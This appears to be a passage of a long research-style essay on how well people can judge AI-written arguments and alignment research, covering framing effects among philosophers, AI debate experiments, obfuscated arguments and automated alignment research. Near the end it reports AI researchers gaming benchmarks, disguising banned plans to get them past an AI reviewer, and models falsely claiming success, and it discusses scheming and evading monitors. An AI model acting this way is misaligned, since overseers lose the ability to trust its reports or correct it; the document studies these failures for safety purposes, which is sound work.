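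In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options stated as the number of people who would die. A second problem, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. The table combines participants' first answers to both problems.

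| Share choosing the gamble | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the wording at random, so at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. If one programme is better, each of these philosophers is wrong under one of the two wordings, which puts the average error rate at 23.5% or more. This minimum doesn't hold if the programmes are equally good, which they may be, since both save 200 people on average. A philosopher who thought they were equally good could let the wording decide without making a mistake.

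The results of the other main test are harder to excuse in this way. Participants read two versions of the trolley problem and rated each action on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad, with a neutral midpoint. In one version, a person saves five people by switching a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the person saves them by pushing someone in front of the boxcar or dropping them there through a trapdoor. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equally good or bad if they read about the switch first, and 56% did if they read about it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger effect of order among the specialists may be due to chance, but there is no sign that expertise helped.

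Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about the trolley problem were no more consistent either.

The evidence that order also affects which general principles philosophers accept is weak. In an earlier study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers who read about the switch first later agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing one, compared with 46% of those who read about the push first. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers use their skill partly to choose principles that justify judgements they have already made. But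 the result didn't replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62% respectively.

The wording effect is better established. In a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. When they analyzed each effect separately, only the one in a problem like the disease problem clearly influenced the philosophers. Laypeople were also influenced by whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the fisherman it would kill or the five swimmers it would spare. Expertise may therefore help with some biases, but Horvath and Wiegmann say that only testing can show which ones. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, also considers the research on wording effects solid, although many famous experiments on other subtle influences have failed to replicate.

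These experiments are limited evidence about how well people check arguments, because participants reacted to short stories and were not asked to find a flaw in an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

The wording effect also doesn't explain well why philosophers disagree, because it pushes those who read the same wording in the same direction. Among philosophers who read the "die" wording, 79% favored the gamble, while 68% of those who read the "saved" wording favored the safe option. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have found a clear majority and no reason to doubt the philosophers' judgment.

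### Whether philosophers agree about good work

Carlsmith qualifies his pessimism. To automate research at the level of top experts, people only have to recognise top-quality work, even if they don't know which philosophical answers are true. He thinks philosophers often agree about the quality of work, especially about whether an argument is new or an objection is forceful. He still considers their remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism.

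There seem to be no published figures on how often philosophy referees or graders agree, so this claim rests on the experience of people in the field. Chalmers partly supports it. He says many philosophers call an argument good, even if they think it fails, when its premises have some independent support and it might persuade someone undecided. But he describes this as a lowered standard, which philosophers adopt once they stop expecting arguments to produce agreement. By that standard, most big questions have good arguments on both sides. An AI trained to meet it could write excellent cases for and against releasing the same system.

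Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, likewise accept that mainstream philosophers widely agree about how to do philosophy, but argue that this agreement doesn't make their standards reliable. They studied how changes in editorial policy at the journal *Mind* affected what it published. Editors who favour one approach could create such agreement by selecting papers that follow it, as recruiters in AI safety can by selecting people who share their views.

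Figures from other fields suggest that agreement about quality is limited almost everywhere. A common measure of agreement, called kappa, is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the two NeurIPS experiments it comes to about a third. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average of only 0.17. Most of those studies compared individual referees, who should agree less than whole committees do.

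*Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* found that referees of theoretical physics papers also agreed only moderately. Their scores correlated at about 0.4 on both rigour and significance, although 86% of the scores were within one point on a six-point scale. Physicists have still settled a great many questions, because they don't rely on referees to settle them and can use experiments to correct a referee's mistake. Philosophers would lack those experiments even if their referees turned out to agree just as much.

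Philosophers may also make less use of the agreement they have. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that they are very reluctant to take other experts' findings for granted, so they rarely combine answers to small questions into an answer to a large one. The staff of a company with thousands of AI-written results would also have to choose between checking everything themselves, which would take too long, and building on results that only someone else had checked.

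### How far alignment resembles philosophy

A safety case for an AI system can fail to persuade for the same reason as the zombie argument. Its readers may agree that the conclusion follows but disagree about a premise, such as "a model that behaves well in these tests will behave well in use". If the developer needs to be 99% sure of the conclusion from the argument alone, the doubts about the premises can't add up to more than one percentage point. With ten premises, the developer's confidence in them must average at least 99.9%.

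Alignment researchers have some advantages over philosophers. Whether a particular model will deceive its users is a question of fact, whereas some philosophical questions may have no objective answer. Philosophers have also spent centuries handing their tractable questions over to the sciences. Alignment is a young field that still has many tractable questions, and these can still count as alignment research once researchers find ways to test them. Philosophy's record therefore probably makes alignment look harder to judge than it is, except on questions that nobody will be able to test before a decision has to be made.

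The effect of wording in the disease problem is a shared bias, and an AI trained on people's verdicts could learn to exploit it. A developer could test for this effect by having a second AI rewrite each argument in the opposite terms and giving the two versions to different checkers. If approval depended on the version, the developer would know that they couldn't rely on either group's verdict.

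## Experiments in which people judge AI-written arguments

Disagreement among experts is only indirect evidence of how well people judge arguments. Experimenters can measure this ability directly by choosing questions with known answers, having AIs argue for right and wrong answers, and counting how often people pick the right one. Several teams have done this, mostly to find out whether a debate between two AIs helps a judge who knows less than the AIs do.

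### A debate experiment from 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. The researchers collected 507 judgements from people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each debate session had four steps.

1. The participant chose between two general statements, for example that scientists have captured an image of a black hole, or that nobody can. The choice showed whether the participant's background belief was true.
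2. The participant chose between two more specific statements on the same subject and rated their confidence.
3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one specific statement each over three rounds. They didn't know what the participant believed.
4. The participant chose between the specific statements again.

A comparison group talked to a single AI adviser instead. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong about half the time. Researchers call this consultancy.

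| | Single adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Gave up a right answer | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Gave up a wrong answer | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Average confidence | 57% → 73% | 58% → 68% |

People who talked to the adviser gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones, yet became much more confident. After a debate, people gave up wrong answers about three times as often as right ones.

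The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. If all 92 people had flipped coins, they would have done at least as well about 9% of the time.

People's final answers depended heavily on their prior beliefs. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those with a true background belief and from 20% to 44% among those with a false one, which is still worse than guessing. But the false belief may have mattered mainly because it led more people to start with a wrong answer. Among participants whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected about a third, whether their background belief was false (13 of 36) or true (6 of 18). These groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference between them.

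Carro and colleagues also put judges into artificial groups of three and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, but groups in which most members held the false background belief reached only 42%. Voting reduces noise in judgements, as it does with peer reviewers, but it can't correct an error that most of the voters share. When judges discussed the debate with each other, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

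### Earlier experiments with a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provided the first clear evidence that debate helps human judges. The judge answered a question about a science fiction story they had not read. Two human debaters who had the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from a university debate team.

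Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single human adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, apparently because GPT-4 argued badly, especially when defending a wrong answer.

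In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with better AI debaters. The AI wrote several versions of each speech, and a second AI picked the most persuasive. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

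Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effect of prior beliefs, because judges have few beliefs about invented stories. In 91% of the 2023 debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Intuition still caused some errors. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition. More often, the honest debater had left out important evidence (46%) or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%).

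Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test what happens when AIs become better at pleasing the judge, which is the main worry about training on people's verdicts. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, because the advisers improved most at defending wrong answers. The opposite happened with debaters, because they improved most at defending right answers. This is some of the best evidence that a well-designed procedure can make persuasive skill help the judge.

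The result probably depends on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to notice. They expect debate to be useful where debaters can point to evidence the judge trusts, such as data or reliable sources. Their debaters were also models trained to be honest, so the experiment doesn't show how a deliberately deceptive AI would do.

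### Judges with strong opinions

People usually have opinions about the questions that matter to them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims about the disease, which experts had already checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim and cited sources.

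Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%. Both groups gained about seven points, so which side people were on didn't limit how much they learned from a debate, though their confidence may have. Among people whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. A single adviser left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, at 60%, but lowered it from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views.

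The error rates with a single adviser are striking. When a wrong adviser opposed a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave it up in 51% of sessions. A right adviser won over a judge who had started with the wrong answer in 75%. A change of mind after talking to the adviser therefore favours the new answer by only

75 / 51 ≈ 1.5 to 1.

After a debate, judges who started out wrong changed their minds 2.5 to 5 times as often as those who started out right, depending on their confidence.

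| Experiment | Task | Unaided | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

In all four experiments, judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. Overall accuracy was much lower on real-world questions than in the hidden-story experiments, but the hidden-story judges also had more practice and could rely on genuine quotations from the one text that settled the answer.

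### Doing better than simply trusting the AI

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that a single adviser who is wrong half the time, like the one in its experiments, is easy to beat. AI judges did better with debate than with that adviser, but not significantly better than when they answered the question on their own. Real AI systems are right much more than half the time on most factual questions, so a judge is useful only if the judge's decisions are more accurate than accepting whatever the AI says.

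*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this more realistic situation. Its 192 participants were given difficult questions with two possible answers and could discuss each one with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew the AI was usually right. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, a simple version of debate.

Reading both sides made people more accurate where the AI was wrong but not more accurate overall, presumably because it also led them to doubt some right answers. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

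Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A judge who overrules it on some questions beats simple trust only if

share of wrong answers overruled > *a* / (1 − *a*) × share of right answers overruled.

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, a judge who overrules 10% of its right answers has to catch more than 30% of its wrong ones to raise overall accuracy. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a judge who overrules just 1% of its right answers has to catch more than 99% of its wrong ones. So as AIs improve, even a skilled judge may stop adding to overall accuracy.

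This condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't if the AI might be dangerous. A judge who catches half of the false claims of safety can be very valuable, even if they also reject many true ones. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, so the gain in cases where the AI was wrong is the more interesting of Recchia and colleagues' results.

The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people who chatted with an AI did better than both the AI alone and people without help. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI on the rest, which works only while people know things the AI doesn't. On factual questions, people who chatted beyond one exchange were less likely to be right, though this may be because they talked longer about harder questions.

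Developers could replace the human judges with AIs, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% when it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games found that every method worked less well as the supervised AI grew stronger.

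### A flaw that nobody can find

A judge who never misjudges an individual step can still lose track of the truth in a long argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe this happening in their experiments with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debater would give an argument so long that the honest debater couldn't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

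Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller prime factors and splits the claim into two parts.

1. The number has no prime factor below some value *X*.
2. The number has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one of these must be false. The honest debater knows that but can't say which without making progress on finding the factors, which would take too much computation. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, nearly every smaller claim is true, and the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct proof.

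Suppose an argument has *n* steps with one flaw among them, and the judge has time to check *k* steps chosen at random. The judge will find the flaw with probability *k*/*n*. If all the checked steps are sound, the odds that the argument contains a flaw change only by a factor of

1 − *k*/*n*.

With 1,000 steps and 20 checks, that factor is 0.98. The judge has learned almost nothing, even though all 20 verdicts were right.

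Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would be a real problem, because an honest debater could probably convince the judge that the proof behind the quick test is simple enough that someone would have found any mistake. They couldn't find a similar reply for their physics questions, which were about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. For each of those questions, they could construct a false argument that looked just like an honest one.

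The honest arguments were also very long. Two of them had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%.

Experts often know things that they can't turn into an argument whose every step a layperson could check. A physicist, for example, may be rightly confident of an answer because of years of experience and still be unable to write out such an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to still hold despite a few. They thought many important decisions don't have arguments like that.

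The difficulty is that finding the flaw takes too much work, not that there is bias, noise or a hidden assumption. The debate would fail even if the judge were excellent and the honest debater knew the right answer.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw in the opponent's argument.

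1. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities. Alice then loses because she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to say which claim was false.

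Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, however well she hides the flaw in her argument, using little more computation than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any dishonest Bob, but only if her argument is *stable* and she can divide her claim into smaller claims that she can settle.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 independent claims to all be true is unstable. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%. If Bob lowers each to 99%, the conclusion falls to 37%, and Alice would have to show that his probabilities are 0.9 percentage points too low. The same change would hardly affect an argument that needs only 60 of the 100 claims to be true. Brown-Cohen and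 colleagues compare a stable argument to software testing, where a reviewer may doubt each individual test, but enough tests can together give good evidence that the program works.

If there is no stable argument for Alice's claim, the procedure rejects it even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. But a company with a correct argument that its AI is safe might then have no way to get that argument accepted.

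The proof also assumes that people answer the simplest questions correctly. A judge whose answers depend on the wording, as many philosophers' answers did in the disease problem, would violate that assumption. The main results are also limited to questions where a suitable proof exists whichever answer is right, and where the judge could in principle check that proof step by step. Nobody knows whether the disputed questions about alignment meet these conditions.

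The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by an incorrect definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors on the July 2026 version. This is a good example of expert checking in a field with formal proofs, where people could agree on what was wrong and how to fix it.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Most judges in the debate experiments were not experts. Si and colleagues tested experts on judging whether a research idea is good, a task closer to what automated alignment research would require.

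In the first study, expert researchers rated ideas for language-model research on a ten-point scale, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI wrote about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and held a tournament to select the best. Another AI picked the winners before any person saw them, and their rank was probably due in part to luck, as it is for top-scoring papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that AI-written ideas in early studies often seemed novel but were less feasible than human ones.

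In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned an idea to each of 43 researchers, who carried it out. Reviewers then scored the results. The table shows how average scores changed from the first review to the second.

| Score | AI-written ideas | Human ideas | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 | 1.84 |
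| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 | 1.83 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 | 1.35 |

The AI's ideas had scored higher than the human ideas on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After the researchers carried out the ideas, the AI's scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. This second gap is not statistically significant, so the follow-up doesn't show that the human ideas were better, but the AI's original lead disappeared.

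If the later scores are right, the first reviewers overrated the effectiveness of the AI's ideas by nearly two points, while their ratings of the human ideas were almost exactly right on average. The difference between these two errors, 1.83 points, is an estimate of their bias in favour of AI-written ideas. This estimate doesn't measure noise, because reviewers could have greatly overrated one human idea and greatly underrated another without changing the average.

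The later scores were also opinions, but the reviewers had experimental results to go on, whereas the first reviewers often had to guess. Si and colleagues considered whether the researchers had changed the ideas too much or the second reviewers had judged something different, and concluded that neither explained the gap. Carrying out a plan usually reveals problems that nobody could see on paper, which could explain why overall scores fell for both groups, but not why the AI's ideas lost so much more.

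The AI that wrote the ideas is now well out of date, and current systems may write better ones, but the people who judge them have presumably changed much less. A company that had relied on the first ratings would have chosen the AI's ideas and learned about the mistake only after paying for the experiments. In conceptual alignment research, often no one can try an idea in time, so a similar bias could go unnoticed.

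### Mathematics that is easy to check

Some AI-written work is so easy to check that the judge's opinions hardly matter. The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Near any point, a map stretches or shrinks space by some factor, called its Jacobian determinant. The conjecture is that if this factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map can't be undone if it sends two different points to the same place.

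In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI Claude Fable. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. For the second point, for example, the last of the three numbers is

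2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Anyone comfortable with fractions can check the rest, and a student who has learned about determinants can check that this one is constant.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". But he thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it, because a typical map of this kind would have a determinant with as many as 1,329 unwanted terms, all of which have to cancel out. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

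Cases like this most clearly support Christiano's and Leike's claim that people can check work they couldn't have produced. To check the map, nobody needed to know how the AI had found it, whether the AI was honest or what its goals were.

A counterexample is about the easiest mathematical result to check, since one is enough to refute a general claim. Long proofs are harder to check, and Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have believed some wrong proofs for years. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that 16 mathematicians have published a declaration warning against announcing results before others can evaluate them. Mathematicians can deal with much of the difficulty of checking a proof by writing it in a formal language and having a computer check every step. They still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they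 meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

An alignment researcher can do the same only for the parts of a problem that someone has stated formally. No one has yet formally stated a claim like "this AI will not deceive its developers next year." A single deception would refute that claim, just as a single map refuted the Jacobian conjecture, but researchers can't write the deception down and check it in advance.

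### Questions without an answer key

All of the debate experiments needed an answer key, which came from the full story, from journal articles or from what the experimenters knew about the subject. These keys had mistakes. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some of their questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers marked as right. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and didn't have experts in each field check them.

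To score judges on a disputed alignment question, an experimenter would first have to know the right answer. One common approach is to compare the answers of non-experts who have AI help with those of experts. That works for medicine or law, where experts mostly agree, but an experimenter who used Christiano's answers as the key would mark Yudkowsky wrong, and vice versa.

Questions with an answer key may also be easier, because decisive evidence exists somewhere and a good debater can point to it. If a question is still open because no such evidence exists yet, style or the judge's prior beliefs may decide the debate. Success on stories and COVID-19 claims is therefore weak evidence that debate would help with the disputes Yudkowsky had in mind. Failure is also weak evidence about those disputes, since people who can't judge claims about supersonic aircraft in a few minutes might do much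 better with months to study a subject they know well.

A good judge should say when the evidence doesn't settle a question. The debate experiments didn't test this, because every question had a right answer that a well-informed judge could find. An experimenter could test it by removing the decisive passage from a story before the debate and seeing whether judges stay near 50%. Many judges would probably become too confident, since the people who talked to a single adviser in 2026 became 16 points more confident without becoming more accurate. Keeping judges uncertain when they should be would be more relevant to alignment than adding a few points of accuracy on questions with known answers.

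## Automated alignment research and the judgements that cannot be tested

In the debate experiments, experimenters told the AIs which answers to argue for. AIs now also do alignment research, and two 2026 publications give different impressions of how well people can check it. Anthropic found that AIs could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, as measured by tests with numerical scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute argued that no such tests exist for the most important judgements in alignment research, and that errors may be harder for people to catch when AIs do the work.

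### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* a system in which copies of the AI Claude Opus 4.8 try to train misbehaviour out of much smaller language models. They chose ten misbehaviours for which public benchmarks already existed. These include sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and deception, which here means saying something under pressure that the model knows to be false.

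1. Four AIs read the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five AI researchers worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another AI read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The AI researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
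5. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five AI researchers could see it.
6. They repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a poor result on one benchmark lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%.

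The AI researchers also faced a held-out benchmark they knew nothing about. The table shows the best overall score for each misbehaviour and what that benchmark tested.

| Misbehaviour | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An AI agent using tools |
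| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about people in new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pressure to accept a false premise |

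The top method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, and the improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also behaved better in nearly every comparison when an AI auditor invented new scenarios and talked to each model for up to five turns. Developing methods against several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because a method the AIs developed against only one didn't generalise.

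The improvements probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only detect a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall could be due to chance, but if the ten measurements were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. They weren't fully independent, because they used the same prompts and several used the same model.

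### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the misbehaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten misbehaviours. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. The AIs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

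This comparison favours the AIs. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the AIs tried roughly 150 methods per misbehaviour and learned from each result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also too high on average. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. The held-out benchmark guards against this kind of luck, much as a second panel of reviewers does.

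The AIs' scores were similar across 30 runs that started with a human idea and 30 that didn't. Human ideas may still be useful, since the AIs in both groups began by reading what people had published.

### Why experts didn't have to agree about alignment

Most of this work is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. Chen and colleagues write that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree that one of these small models now deceives less often on a test without resolving any of their disagreements.

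That is a little too strong, because people chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, and AIs graded many of the free-form answers. But these judgements are much easier than judging 1,601 proposed methods one by one, because people can make them once, before any AI starts trying to raise the score, and anyone who doubts a benchmark can read its questions.

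The AI researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer (some attempts did more than one of these). None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, the monitor can only count the cheating it catches, and Chen and colleagues say their AIs weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The AI researchers, reviewers and auditor were all versions of Claude, so they might also share blind spots.

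In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. But the 65% is weaker evidence than the results for the small models, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score in the AI auditor's conversations, which had served as an independent test in the main experiments.

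As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, none of this shows that AIs can do the parts of alignment research that have no benchmark. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Claude already writes almost all of the research code and reads most of the transcripts, but he adds that fuzzy tasks, such as those that require research taste, may become the bottleneck.

### Tasks that people supervise badly

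The AI Security Institute's paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about those fuzzy tasks. It considers a plan in which each generation of AIs helps show that the next one is safe. The research at each stage leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't scheming. An AI is scheming if it secretly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

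They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming themselves, and argue that the plan could still fail. If the AIs found no way to align their successor, the developer would know and could stop. A convincing assessment with an unnoticed error is more dangerous, because the developer would release the successor.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, even though they would struggle to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is *systematically* flawed, and think a safety assessment depends on at least two of them. One is judging relevance. Researchers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to seize power, so they study something else, such as its answers to honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about what it would do. Another is combining many pieces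 of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Developers trying to make AI more capable can usually test their judgements by training a model and measuring it on a benchmark, and they can try again if the score is bad. People assessing safety may not get a second try if they wrongly judge a model to be safe.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI-written research than in human research. The most general is that developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

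Suppose researchers make 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Reviewers then miss 50 of the 100 errors. Now suppose training stops an AI from making the errors that reviewers would have caught, so it makes only 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. At the same catch rates, reviewers catch only 18% of the AI's errors, but about 41 errors reach the final assessment instead of 50. Optimising for approval therefore does more harm than good only if the AI also learns to make new errors that people find convincing, as Yudkowsky expects.

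AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An AI might put its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never check the file name. Copies of one AI are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, and the amount of work they produce would pressure reviewers to hurry.

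The remaining reason is that research on superintelligence may need arguments that people can't follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five, but if it is right, better reviewers and more time wouldn't solve the problem.

Current AIs sometimes make misleading claims about their work when they can't do a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results are weak evidence that people would miss such claims, because the testers caught them.

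A developer who knows that AI-written research contains hidden errors can trust each result less. That would waste a lot of good work, and whether it prevents overconfidence depends on how the developer combines the results.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

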